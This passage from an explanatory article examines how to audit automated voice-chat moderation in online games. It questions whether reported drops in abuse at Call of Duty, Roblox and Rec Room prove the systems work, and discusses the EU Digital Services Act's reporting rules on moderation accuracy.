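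The audit also ran into problems that a voice test would face. Twitch repeatedly banned the automated accounts, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts. Some messages reached neither the chat nor the list of blocked messages. The researchers suspect that an earlier filter removed them, so an outsider can't always tell which part of a system acted.

Voice chat would be harder to test. Testers could play recordings into one account and listen on another, but most voice chat issues only an occasional warning or mute rather than a decision on each clip, so a mute after ten minutes doesn't show which sentence caused it. A private room would keep strangers from hearing the abuse, but it might have no moderation. GamesBeat's *Rec Room reduces toxic chat incidences by 70% with intelligent voice moderation* quotes the company as saying that ToxMod runs in all public rooms. A platform could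 solve both problems by giving auditors a closed room with moderation switched on and a record of every decision.

### What falling abuse figures can show

Platforms usually offer a different kind of evidence, that abuse has fallen since they introduced moderation. Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, did so in its September 2026 progress report. According to GamerHeadlines' *Activision* (2026), the company compared the first six months after the release of Black Ops 7 with similar periods for Black Ops 6 and Warzone. About 40% fewer players were exposed to harmful voice chat, and there were about 50% fewer offenders and 16% fewer repeat offenders. *Call of Duty Reports About 40% Less Harmful Voice Chat Exposure* (Kicevski, 2026) gives the same figures. Activision credits earlier detection and more effective moderation.

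That may be right, but the figures don't show it, because neither account explains how Activision measured exposure. If it counted the violations its software detected, a fall in recall from 61% to 37% would also produce a 40% drop, with no change in what players hear.

The smaller fall in repeat offenders means that, if both figures count people, repeat offenders now make up a larger share of all offenders. For example, if there were once 100 offenders, including 20 repeat offenders, there would now be 50, including 17 repeat offenders, or 34%. Moderation may have discouraged occasional offenders while a persistent group carried on.

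Other changes arrived with Black Ops 7. In its November 2025 report, Call of Duty announced a setting, available from launch, that lets players control in one place who can talk to them. Players who shut out strangers would hear less abuse even if nobody spoke more politely. Call of Duty also announced voice moderation in Australia and New Zealand, and in Italian, which would increase the count of detected abuse. A new game may also attract different players.

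Roblox says that abuse reports in the US fell by more than 50% per hour of speech after it launched its first classifier and began notifying players of violations. Because this is an hourly rate, people talking less can't by itself explain the fall. But the number of reports depends on players' willingness to report abuse as well as on how much abuse there is. In Call of Duty's January 2024 report, only one in five users had reported the behaviour that the voice system detected. If that share dropped to one in ten, perhaps because players saw the software acting without their reports, the number of reports would halve even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

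Roblox also made more than 40 safety improvements in 2024, including new parental controls. It reported smaller reductions from the initial rollout, with 15.3% fewer reports of severe voice abuse and 11.4% fewer violations per minute of speech. Those figures may be closer to the early effect of the classifier and its notifications, since other changes had less time to add up. Rec Room's 70% fall in toxic voice incidents is also hard to attribute to a single change, because it took 18 months, during which the company also experimented with its moderation policies and changed the product.

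These are the main rival explanations and ways to check them:

| What else could lower the figures | How to check |
|---|---|
| Less talking, or fewer players using public voice chat | Divide by hours of speech that strangers can hear |
| A different mix of players | Follow the same accounts before and after |
| Evasion, or a less sensitive system | Have people label a random sample, whatever the software decided |
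| Fewer complaints about the same abuse | Ask a random sample of players what they heard |
| Other safety changes at the same time | Introduce the system in some regions first, chosen at random |

Labelling a random sample takes fairly little work. If the true share of clips containing violations fell by 40%, from 3% to 1.8%, sampling about 2,550 clips from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The two samples together would contain about 21 hours of audio. The platform would need more clips if a few players produced most of the violations, and labellers would have to apply the same rules to both periods.

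A randomised rollout would give the best causal evidence. Roblox has already randomised the length of suspensions for hundreds of thousands of users, so the method is practical. The trial has to last long enough to capture effects that persist after a suspension, because Roblox (2025) reports that suspensions reduce reoffending and complaints for up to three weeks. It should also randomise whole regions or communities rather than individual players, since an unmoderated player still benefits if a moderated teammate becomes more polite.

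### What European law requires platforms to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports on their moderation, with exemptions for small firms. If a service uses automated moderation, Article 15 requires indicators of the software's accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break these indicators down by official EU language. This breakdown could expose gaps like the one between Polish and Czech in Roblox's figures.

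However, the Act doesn't specify a test set or a formula, and those choices can greatly change the result. Accuracy is especially unhelpful when violations are rare. If 3% of clips are violations, software that never flags anything is 97% accurate.

An error rate based on successful appeals can mislead just as badly. In the earlier example of 100,000 clips at 3% prevalence, the system flags 1,746 violations and 970 harmless clips. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged players appeal and all of them win, the platform can report that 97 of its 2,716 decisions were wrong, an error rate of 3.6%, when the true rate is 36%. The reported rate also leaves out the 1,254 violations that the system missed, because only flagged clips lead to appeals.

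A more useful report would give recall and the false positive rate on a random sample labelled by people, along with the number of clips and the threshold. Regulators could also ask for separate results for voice, since a weak voice system can go unnoticed when its results are combined with those for a much larger volume of typed messages. Results broken down by language still don't show the effects of accents, noise and deliberate evasion, which only a staged test can measure properly.
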